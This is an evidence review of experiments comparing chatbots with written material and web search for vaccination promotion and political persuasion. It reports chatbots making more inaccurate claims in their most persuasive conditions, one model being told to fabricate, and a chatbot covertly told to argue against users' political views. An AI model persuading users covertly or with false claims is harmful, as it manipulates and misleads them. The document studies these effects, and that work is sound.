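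Written material doesn't always do so well. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 915 Americans aged 45 to 75, none of whom reported ever having been screened for bowel cancer. Each either read a neutral text, a patient summary from a medical journal or one message by GPT-4.1, or talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which people work out their own reasons to change.

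Compared with the neutral text, the chatbot increased intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points more, the single AI message by 12.9 and the journal's summary by 7.5. AI was therefore more effective than expert material here, but conversation doesn't seem to be the reason, because the single message did nearly as well as the chatbot, although people couldn't reply to it and spent three minutes less on it.

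The researchers did not establish that the chatbot and the single message were equivalent. They treated differences of up to about 4.3 points as negligible, but the 90% interval ran from 3.1 points in favour of the message to 4.8 in favour of the chatbot. For colonoscopy, neither form of AI did better than the journal's summary.

Differences in the quality of the comparison texts might explain why AI did better than the text on stool tests but not on HPV. In the stool-test trial, the journal's summary of official screening recommendations was slightly harder to read than the AI texts, and people found it less empathetic. GPT-4.1 also tailored its message to the reader's age and gender. The American HPV material came partly from a CDC page on reasons to get vaccinated, so it argued for vaccination. But the two trials differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation by comparing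 one chatbot with both a good and a bad text on the same subject.

An experiment from before large language models also found that good arguments can persuade people without a conversation. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) gave people answers to common objections to genetically modified food. Some could see all the arguments at once, and others picked the ones they wanted from a chatbot. Both groups became much more favourable towards genetically modified food, and the experiment found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

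Talking to a person can work better than reading a leaflet. In *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, 733 mothers in two French maternity hospitals either talked to a trained midwife about childhood vaccines or received a leaflet. The conversation had a modest advantage. It reduced vaccine hesitancy by 5.8 points more than the leaflet did on a 100-point scale, and raised the intention to vaccinate by 0.6 points more on a 10-point scale. But a mother who has just given birth may trust a midwife on the ward more than an online participant trusts a chatbot, so this is only weak evidence that a better chatbot would beat a leaflet.

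### What was left after six weeks

Sehgal and colleagues asked the parents about HPV again after 15 and 45 days. The government material's effect had fallen from 0.53 standard deviations to 0.18 at 15 days and 0.17 at 45 days. The 45-day effect was 5.88 points, a little under half of the original gain in points. Neither chatbot had a detectable effect at 45 days.

ReachMD also reports that the conversational chatbot still had an effect at 15 days, with a d of 0.11, while the default one did not. With roughly 300 parents in each group, the confidence interval for an effect that small would normally include zero. The result is therefore poor evidence that a conversational style makes the effect last longer.

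Guntuku, the trial's senior author, told Scheffler that the effect of the official page "actually lasted longer", but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In groups of this size, an effect of 0.17 is only just distinguishable from zero, and the trial could have missed a slightly smaller effect from the chatbots. A significant result for the page and a non-significant one for the chatbots therefore doesn't show that the page did better. The published conclusion, that official material "may match or exceed" short chatbot conversations, is closer to what the data support.

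### From intention to vaccination

No group reported more vaccinations than the no-message group at either follow-up. But the trial was unlikely to detect an effect of realistic size, so the changes in intention may still have affected whether people got vaccinated.

Parents had rated their chance of vaccinating within 12 months, but the last follow-up came after 45 days, about an eighth of that period. If the 13.5-point gain was entirely real and the extra vaccinations were spread evenly over the year, the government material would have raised the share of vaccinated children by about 1.7 percentage points by day 45. If 3% of the no-message group had vaccinated by then, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of 300 would extend nearly 3 points either way. The trial would therefore probably have missed the effect even if every parent had answered sincerely.

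Participants also saw a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy, but neither the chatbots nor the government material led more American parents to click on it. This gives more reason for doubt, because clicking takes only a second and one would expect at least some of the newly persuaded parents to do it.

Other studies also find that many people who intend to get a vaccine don't get it. *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination* (2026) surveyed 547 health professionals. Of the 316 who said they had intended to get a flu vaccine, 96 (30%) had not had one in the previous season. Intention still mattered, since only 13% of those who hadn't intended to get the vaccine had received it. *Association of the HPV vaccination intention‒behavior gap with ehealth literacy* (2026) found that, among female college students in China, fewer than half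 of those who intended to get the HPV vaccine did so. Students with higher incomes were more likely to follow through.

Buttenheim, a co-author of the HPV trial, told Scheffler that vaccination is "more than a communication problem". A lack of time, money or access to a doctor can stop a parent who has already decided to vaccinate.

### A chatbot for parents at ten Chinese schools

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can increase vaccination comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 classes from ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province to either a chatbot for the parents of girls or usual care, meaning any existing local vaccine promotion. The analysis covered 2,671 parents whose daughters had neither had the vaccine nor booked it.

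The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew on a database that public health experts had checked. Parents could use it whenever they liked for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link every four days as a reminder.

| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% (17) | 0.1% (1) |
| Vaccination booked | 5.8% (75) | 1.7% (24) |
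| Either | 7.1% (92) | 1.8% (25) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% (635) | 17.6% (242) |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that parents with the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to vaccinate or book (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 5.97). Most of the difference is in bookings, which parents reported themselves, while the researchers checked vaccinations against official records. Parents often wait six months or more for the vaccine version most of them prefer, so the trial can't show how many bookings led to an injection.

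This result seems to contradict the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, but the two trials tested quite different things.

| | Sehgal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the chatbot | One chat of at least three minutes | Two weeks, with reminders |
| Comparison condition | No message, or government material | Usual local promotion |
| Booking information in the chatbot's database | No such database | Yes |
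| Main outcome | Stated likelihood of vaccinating | Vaccinated or booked |
| Willingness at the start | 27 out of 100 on average | About 73% of parents willing |

The main obstacle to concluding that a chatbot is better than official material is the comparison with usual care, in which parents received no new text to read and no reminders. A message every four days linking to a good official page might have produced many of the same bookings, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders themselves may have increased parents' interest.

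The two trials differ less in duration than they appear to. Parents had two weeks to use the chatbot, but the typical user logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, slightly less than the minimum for a chat in the other trial. However, parents could choose when to use the chatbot and could talk to a doctor or nurse afterwards.

Access to appointments probably explains much of the rest. The chatbot's database covered where to get the vaccine and how to book it, and users often asked about cost, scheduling and availability. The share of parents willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. The chatbot therefore seems to have helped parents who were already willing to follow through, rather than persuading unwilling ones. Knowledge of HPV improved by 0.7 points on a 10-point test compared with usual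 care.

The two results on vaccination are compatible. The Chinese trial raised the vaccination rate, as opposed to the booking rate, by 1.2 percentage points. In a group of 300, that would be about four extra children, too few for the trial by Sehgal and colleagues to detect.

### A chatbot against a video in Hong Kong

A Hong Kong trial comes closer to a fair comparison of effects on actual vaccination, though its chatbot was not a large language model. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 374 people aged 65 or over who had never had the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can be fatal. The vaccine was free for them.

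Both groups received messages through a chatbot on WhatsApp in four months. The comparison group got a link to a standard three-minute video with the same information the government was already publicising. In the other group, the chatbot first asked whether people meant to get the vaccine. People who said no saw a video about the risks of the disease, while those who were interested but had no plans saw one about safety and side effects. People who were ready got the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals, and the chatbot asked them to choose a time and place. They could also type questions, which the software matched by keyword to prepared answers.

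A year after the programme ended, 29.4% of the tailored group had received the vaccine, compared with 18.7% of the video group (relative risk 1.57, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.28). Everyone who reported a vaccination sent in a receipt. In the tailored group, 80% completed at least one session, compared with 58% in the video group. This difference in completion gives some support to Sehgal's point that people may be more willing to use something interactive than to read or watch standard material.

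Conversation probably accounted for only a small part of the effect. Only 70 of the 187 people in the tailored group asked any questions, and they asked 164 in total. Choosing the right video for each person and helping them plan a visit seem more likely to explain it, and a simple web form could do both. But the trial changed all these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

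The team behind the three-country HPV trial now hopes to test chatbots that help book appointments, send reminders and liaise with clinicians, according to Scheffler. The University of Maryland's *UMD researchers will use AI to help boost HPV vaccine confidence* describes two trials planned by researchers there. The first would compare an HPV chatbot with a standard CDC pamphlet online, and the second would take place in Baltimore clinics, including pediatricians' offices. A parent who changes their mind in a clinic may be able to act on it the same day.

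## Political persuasion: dialogue against a written message

On vaccination, a chatbot that argued for the vaccine was about as persuasive as a good official page. Experiments on political opinions have found larger effects, and many reports that chatbots can sway voters are based on them. The size of these effects depends heavily on the model's instructions and on what the comparison group did.

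### Nine points on a 100-point scale

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three of these experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. UK adults on Prolific rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The system prompt told the model to argue for the position. The positions came from a politically balanced set of 707. People could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, and the experiments produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. In total, 42,357 different people took part. The reported total of nearly 77,000 participants counts some of them more than once.

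On average, people who talked with a model moved 9.4 points further towards the side it argued for than a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect was 1.2 points for the smallest model and 10.5 for GPT-4.5. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by about three points, from 8.6 for the August 2024 version to 11.8 for the March 2025 version. The developer's later training therefore made about as much difference as the researchers would expect from building a model with 100 times the computing power.

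The largest shift, 26.1 points, applies only to people who initially disagreed with the position and had the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training. To estimate it, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. Among everyone in those conversations, the shift was 15.9 points.

### What a 200-word message achieved

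In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it.

| Model and time | Effect of the message (points) | Extra effect of conversation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediately | 6.05 | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) |
| GPT-4.5, immediately | 6.9 | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) |
| GPT-4o, one month later | 3.00 | 0.10 (roughly −1.7 to 1.9) |

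Conversation was clearly more persuasive at first. The paper reports an advantage of 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, but the 41% looks too low, because GPT-4o's advantage of 2.94 is nearly half of the message's effect of 6.05. A message that takes about a minute to read had two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation, a little less than the 79% in *Just the Facts*, where the message also answered each reader's own reasons.

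A month later, the advantage had disappeared. The conversation had kept 36% of its effect and the message about half, which left both groups about three points from the comparison group. The confidence interval still allows for a lead of nearly two points for conversation, but the narrowing of the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.019). Hackenburg and colleagues present the follow-up as evidence that conversations change attitudes durably, and it is equally good evidence that a short written message does too.

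The experiments didn't include a longer text, so some of the immediate gap could come from the extra facts in a conversation.

### The number of claims

To find out what made some conversations more persuasive, the researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Asking people about their own views first, a method called deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction.

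Strategies that led to more factual claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. This is fairly strong evidence that information matters, but a prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone and structure of an answer.

If each claim adds 0.3 points, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the written message to explain its advantage of about three points. The average conversation in the experiments had only 5.6 claims in total. The number of claims therefore probably explains only part of the advantage, unless the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had many more claims than that.

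In a later series of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared recent models with human persuaders, using a chat about a neutral topic as the control. The models shifted people's views by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters shifted them by 8.3. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at the debaters' speed, the number of claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with debaters who had received extra coaching.

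This is better evidence than the comparison of strategies, because the model kept the same aim and the conversations had the same number of turns. The limit also made the chats less enjoyable, but its largest effects were on how much people felt they had learned and how strong they found the arguments. The loss was about 0.17 points per claim, so extra claims may matter less once a conversation has a dozen.

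A good short text seems to persuade at least as well as a live chat with an untrained person. In these experiments, ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers moved theirs by 6.9. The AI-written messages in the earlier experiments moved readers by 6 to 7 points without any conversation. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed.

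The amount of argument also helps explain why Velez and colleagues found such a small effect when a chatbot inserted arguments about a universal basic income into everyday conversations. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of them. When it did, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat, which had ten times the effect.

### More claims, and more false ones

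The most persuasive conditions also produced less accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. These ratings correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other strategies.

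| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims (approximate) | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.8 |

People in the most persuasive conditions therefore read about three times as many accurate claims as average and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones. The experiments didn't test which claims people believed, so it's unclear whether they ended up better informed. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05), which gives some reason for concern.

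The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from false claims. One model was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told to use facts. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence from all the conditions together, where inaccurate claims added no detectable persuasion beyond their contribution to the total number of claims.

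### Candidates in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Similar experiments followed before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

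The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. People who already supported the candidate became only slightly more favourable. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In all three countries, the chatbots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

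Participants were randomly assigned to one of two chatbots with opposite aims. A difference between the two groups would combine the effects of both chatbots, as in the experiments with opposite search queries, while a before-and-after change would include any drift unrelated to the chat. Either way, the figures aren't directly comparable with the 9.4 points for policy issues, which were measured against people who heard no argument. Nature Asia mentions no group that read a leaflet or searched the web. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more wary than ordinary users.

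### Smaller experiments that found no advantage for dialogue

Not every experiment has found that conversation persuades people more than text. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) randomly assigned 200 Hebrew speakers to receive arguments from either a human or a GPT-4 bot, in either a Telegram chat or a written paragraph on each topic. Before and after, participants answered five yes-or-no questions on issues such as a tax on fatty food.

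| Partner | Answers changed after conversation | Answers changed after written text |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Human | 23.6% | 21.2% |

The study detected no added effect from dialogue, but each group had only 50 people and 250 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% interval for the 0.8-point difference between the bot and the text would run from about −6 to 8 points. Conversation could therefore have changed about 40% more answers than text did, which is close to the advantage in the much larger UK experiments.

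The researchers also counted changed answers in either direction. The bot's opinions were random, so it agreed with some people from the start, and any of them who switched moved away from its view. Havin and Kleinman found that people were more likely to switch when the bot disagreed with them, especially in conversation and less consistently after reading its paragraphs. Conversation may therefore have moved more people towards the bot's view, even though the totals were the same. Every group either talked or read, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed anyway.

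The bot also had little chance to make many claims, which is the models' main strength, because it covered five topics in one chat and a second model shortened its messages and matched them to the participant's style. If the number of claims matters as much as the larger experiments suggest, a bot like this would probably have little advantage over a written paragraph.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that interactive messages on controversial issues in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how persuasive models were relative to humans, and found no significant difference between eight results from single messages and four from interactive exchanges (p = 0.525). Because the measure is relative, conversation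 could make both models and humans more persuasive without changing this result.

Together, the smaller studies don't contradict a modest immediate advantage for conversation. The UK experiments are much better evidence because they measured the advantage precisely and found it with two models.

### A model with no side to argue

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested conversations closer to ordinary use. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models. The comparison group talked about travel, and the others discussed a topic such as tax reform or the design of chatbots. In these political chats, the models were told only not to reveal their name or developer. Participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

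Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on US political issues and 1.30 on AI policy. The first figure would be 9.4 on a 100-point scale, which matches the average shift in the UK experiments only by coincidence, because the two measure different things. Hewitt and colleagues ignored the direction of each change, so opposite movements add up instead of cancelling out. The 0.94 also includes the small differences that appear whenever people rate the same proposal twice.

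To judge whether the models' influence was desirable, the researchers compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with results from deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the chats (p = 0.02 for US politics and 0.01 for AI policy). The travel group showed no significant relationship, but it had only a quarter of the participants, so a weak relationship would have been harder to detect.

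Deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on average, while the chats left the gap about the same. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the chats, although the difference from the travel group wasn't significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with their users more than a person from the other party would, but they didn't test this.

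### Why chatbots can persuade and still tie with search

None of these experiments had a group that searched the web, as far as their published designs show. They also differ from the UK trial that compared chat with search in the model's task and in how the researchers measured change.

| Experiment | Side the model argued | Comparison | What counted as change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Assigned | No persuasive chat, or a written message | Movement towards the assigned side |
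| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Assigned | Neutral chat, or human persuaders | Movement towards the assigned side |
| Lin and colleagues | Assigned candidate | Random assignment between rival candidates' chatbots | Support for the candidate |
| Havin and Kleinman | Random opinion | Written text, or a human partner | Any changed answer |
| Hewitt and colleagues | None | Chat about travel | Change in either direction, and average shifts |
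| Luettgau and colleagues, main trial | None | Web search | Belief in true statements against false ones |

The first three rows and the last are compatible. A model that supplies many claims for one side can move people towards it, while a model that only answers questions can leave them about as well informed as a search would. The UK trial's test of a persuasive prompt doesn't contradict this, because Luettgau and colleagues averaged the results for opposite sides.

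Comparing the chatbot with ordinary web search in the persuasion experiments would probably give about the same result as comparing it with doing nothing. Researchers assign the side the chatbot argues, and people who search for themselves have no reason to move towards that side on average. The chatbot's advantage over search would therefore come mainly from having been assigned a side to argue.

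To test whether conversation itself gives the chatbot an advantage, researchers would need to give the search group equally one-sided material and as much time to read it. The two groups' results might then be much closer, since one-sided Google results also had large effects in Leung and Urminsky's experiments.

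## What single-session online studies cannot show

In most trials comparing chatbots with web search, people used one tool once, for a few minutes, then immediately rated their beliefs or wrote down what they had learned. Because researchers assigned the tools at random, a difference in these immediate results probably comes from the tool. But the difference may not last, and it may not appear among people who choose their own tool, have heard bad things about chatbots or use a newer model.

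### How long the effects last

Follow-up results vary widely. In one experiment, the effect of a debunking dialogue hadn't detectably faded after two months, but in another, about half of it was gone after one month. Neither HPV chatbot had a detectable effect on parents' intentions at 45 days.

Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either argued in favour of it or covered both sides. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.10. The researchers also planned a survey four weeks after the main experiment, but cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect. As a result, nobody knows how long the much larger effect of one openly persuasive conversation lasted.

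Neither the UK trial nor the GESIS study questioned people again later. If people forget a chatbot's answers faster than information they pieced together from several web pages, a tie after nine minutes could become an advantage for search after a month.

#### A month of judging news with a chatbot

People who use a chatbot repeatedly might also get better or worse at judging claims by themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested this with 67 British and American adults from Prolific. Each took part in three 40-minute sessions, two weeks apart, and each session had three steps:

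1. People judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated fakes.
2. They discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and then judged them again.
3. They judged four new items without help.

Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the chatbot, but on the new items it was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. People became worse at spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

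The results fit the title's claim that people built no lasting skill. Rani and colleagues also suggest that AI may make people worse at detecting misinformation in the long term, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The best measure of a lasting change is how well people did at the start of each session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. That score fell by 6.8 points over the month (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise), so it may not have changed.

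The clear decline appeared only at the end of the sessions, when people may have been tired or out of the habit of checking for themselves. It was also small in absolute terms. With four new items per session, a 15.3-point drop means the average person got about 0.6 fewer right.

As Rani and colleagues acknowledge, the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI. People who judge fake news for a third time might do worse simply because they are bored. No one used web search either, so the study can't show whether searching would have built more skill. The final sample was only 64% of the 105 people recruited, because 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

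The 21-point gain depends on the chatbot being right about every item. The researchers started with 55 items and removed the six it misjudged. People who were wrong at first switched to the correct answer in 81% of conversations, and they might have followed the chatbot just as readily if it had been wrong.

### Choosing the tool and the topic

Researchers usually decide which tool participants use and what they look up, but outside a study people choose both. They may stop reading after one sentence, or ask a chatbot and then check its answer on Google.

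Even in a perfectly run trial, random assignment could hide the effect of people choosing their own tool. Suppose half the population learns more from chatbots, the other half learns more from searching, and everyone knows which suits them. A trial that assigns tools at random would show no average difference between them, although in ordinary life each tool would be better for the people who use it. Researchers could test for this by adding a group whose members choose their own tool.

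Choice of topic matters for persuasion because a chatbot can't argue about a subject that never comes up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) points out that people must receive a message before they can accept it, and that most tests of chatbots ignore whether they would receive it. In its simulations, persuading one voter by chatbot cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The researchers still considered the threat to democracy small, because it is hard to get large numbers of people into such conversations.

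#### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez and colleagues came closest to testing persuasion in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. For 1,422 of the 3,160 participants, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view of a universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening.

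The researchers had expected nearly everyone in this group to come across the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. So the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the service, and by the end 60% of the group had seen the chatbot mention the policy at least once. Other political subjects came up even less often than the economy. Immigration featured in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

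But the lack of openings explains only a small part of the weak result. To estimate the effect on people who actually received the arguments, the researchers divided the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by the increase in exposure, which was 51 percentage points:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only a fifth of the 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Open persuasion had roughly ten times the effect of hidden persuasion. A factor of two comes from people who never received the hidden arguments, and the remaining factor of five must have other causes, such as how brief those arguments were. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14, although this comparison isn't randomised.

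The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot has trouble slipping politics into conversations about other subjects. It is much weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot a political question, because they have chosen the subject and will probably read a full answer. The experiment also had no group that used web search.

Repeated use may influence which tool people use next. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those whose model drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about them differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers studied people's behaviour towards AI, not their beliefs about facts. Still, a small change in how often someone asks a chatbot could matter more over a year than any one answer.

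### Guessing what the researchers want

After eight minutes with a chatbot that disputes their theory, participants can easily guess why they are being asked the same question again. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much such guesses affect results by telling some participants the purpose of the experiment in advance. They repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, and knowing the purpose did not change the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also conclude, after reviewing the evidence, that the impact is probably limited.

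These findings may not carry over fully to conversations with chatbots. Mummolo and Peterson note that laboratory participants pick up hints mainly by talking with the researchers, which they can't do in an online questionnaire. A chatbot that argues with people brings back some of the social pressure of those conversations. The 2019 blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* discusses another explanation, from a researcher named Sood, that people may fail to act on hints because they barely read the survey. People who have to write replies to a chatbot are probably more attentive.

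A modest demand effect could also be large compared with the differences these studies measure. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, gave participants hints about what the researchers expected in 11 standard tasks and estimated limits on the demand effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is small compared with the effect of a debunking dialogue, but about the same as the entire gain in knowledge in the UK trial.

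Comparing chat with search is less vulnerable to experimenter demand than comparing it with an irrelevant chat. Both groups research the same topic and answer the same questions, so a wish to seem well informed should raise both groups' scores. The remaining risk is that participants expect one tool to do better. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) pushed groups in opposite directions. This never hid or reversed a real effect, but it sometimes created a false effect in larger online samples.

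#### Paid online panels

Many of these experiments recruited people who regularly take part in paid online studies. Some answer carelessly, and others may use software to answer for them. In one of the two experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 312 of 2,361 recruits (13%) failed checks for inattention and automated answers.

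Panel members may also be easier to persuade. When Velez and colleagues tested openly persuasive conversations about a universal basic income on Prolific, the effect was 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the voters in their main experiment. But the difference may instead be because those voters had already answered questions about the policy every week for months, which could have made their opinions firmer.

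Even when a study recruits outside the panels, the people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Velez and colleagues invited nearly five million voters to get 3,160 participants, who were more likely than other registered voters to be Democrats and to have voted in recent elections.

### What people have heard about the chatbot

Participants usually use the chatbot without first hearing anyone criticise it, but in public debate, politicians accuse chatbots of bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations on 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change each person's mind in three exchanges. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed.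 The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

| What people read first | Average fall in agreement (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| Biased towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

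With no warning, 34% of people completely gave up the mistaken view, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. People who read the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

The 28% reduction is probably an underestimate. Part of the fall in every group would probably have happened without the chatbot, but the experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so it couldn't measure that part. If it was 0.3 points, the chatbot's effect would be 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 with the strongest warning, a reduction of 38%.

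When Orchinik and Rand warned people that a chatbot can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side, attitude change fell by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) across two experiments with 3,208 participants. A milder notice that AI can be biased in general made almost no difference. People may be more on guard when they know a chatbot may be trying to persuade them than when they know it may be biased. Some of the reduction could also be a demand effect, since a warning suggests that the researchers expect people to resist.

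Chatbots' influence on beliefs is not fixed. It could fall if more people come to see chatbots as partisan, or differ between supporters of different parties. Nobody seems to have tested whether warning people that Google is partisan would weaken the effect of search results, so it is unclear whether a loss of trust would favour search over chatbots.

The people who are hardest to persuade may never discuss their beliefs with a chatbot. Goel (2025) raises this limitation of her own research in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*. In that research, 29% of people moved from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one after talking to GPT-4o. Goel also notes that most experiments lack the hostility and misinformation that surround the same beliefs elsewhere.

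### Old models

Many of the best-known results come from GPT-4o and other models released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, which may give different answers, search the web more often or argue better. In the Prolific experiment by Velez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly one and a half times the effect of DeepSeek V3.2 when given the same task.

Newer chatbots aren't always more accurate. According to NewsGuard (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026, the rate was more than 28% for 11 chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tests claims that are circulating at the time, so some of the change may come from harder claims. Even so, a trial that found no difference between chatbots and web search when chatbots repeated 18% of false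 claims might have found one a year later.

DiGiuseppe and Robison defend their use of GPT-4.1 by arguing that models with more advanced reasoning have brought only limited gains in persuasion. Even if that is true, such models could still differ in how well they inform people. A result that holds for several models, such as the importance of factual claims, is more likely to apply to the next model than any particular effect size is.

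### How many people a trial needs

Most trials of chat against search are too small to detect the differences one might realistically expect. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the tools would be about a third of the whole effect of doing research in the UK trial, which is enough to be interesting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group must be

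n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.05, n is about 6,300 per group, or 12,600 people in total.

Asking people the same questions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed per group. If the correlation between their first and second answers is r, researchers can multiply that number by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 gives a multiplier of 0.36, so each group needs about 2,300 people. However, the first questions reveal what the study is about, which may create a demand effect. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that many researchers have avoided asking beforehand for this reason, but cites strong evidence from Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) that doing so makes estimates much more precise.

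The next table applies the same formula in reverse. It shows the smallest difference that each study had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Study | People per group | Smallest d, no earlier measure | Smallest d, earlier measure with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | about 40 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | about 97 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Luettgau and colleagues, main trial | about 570 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
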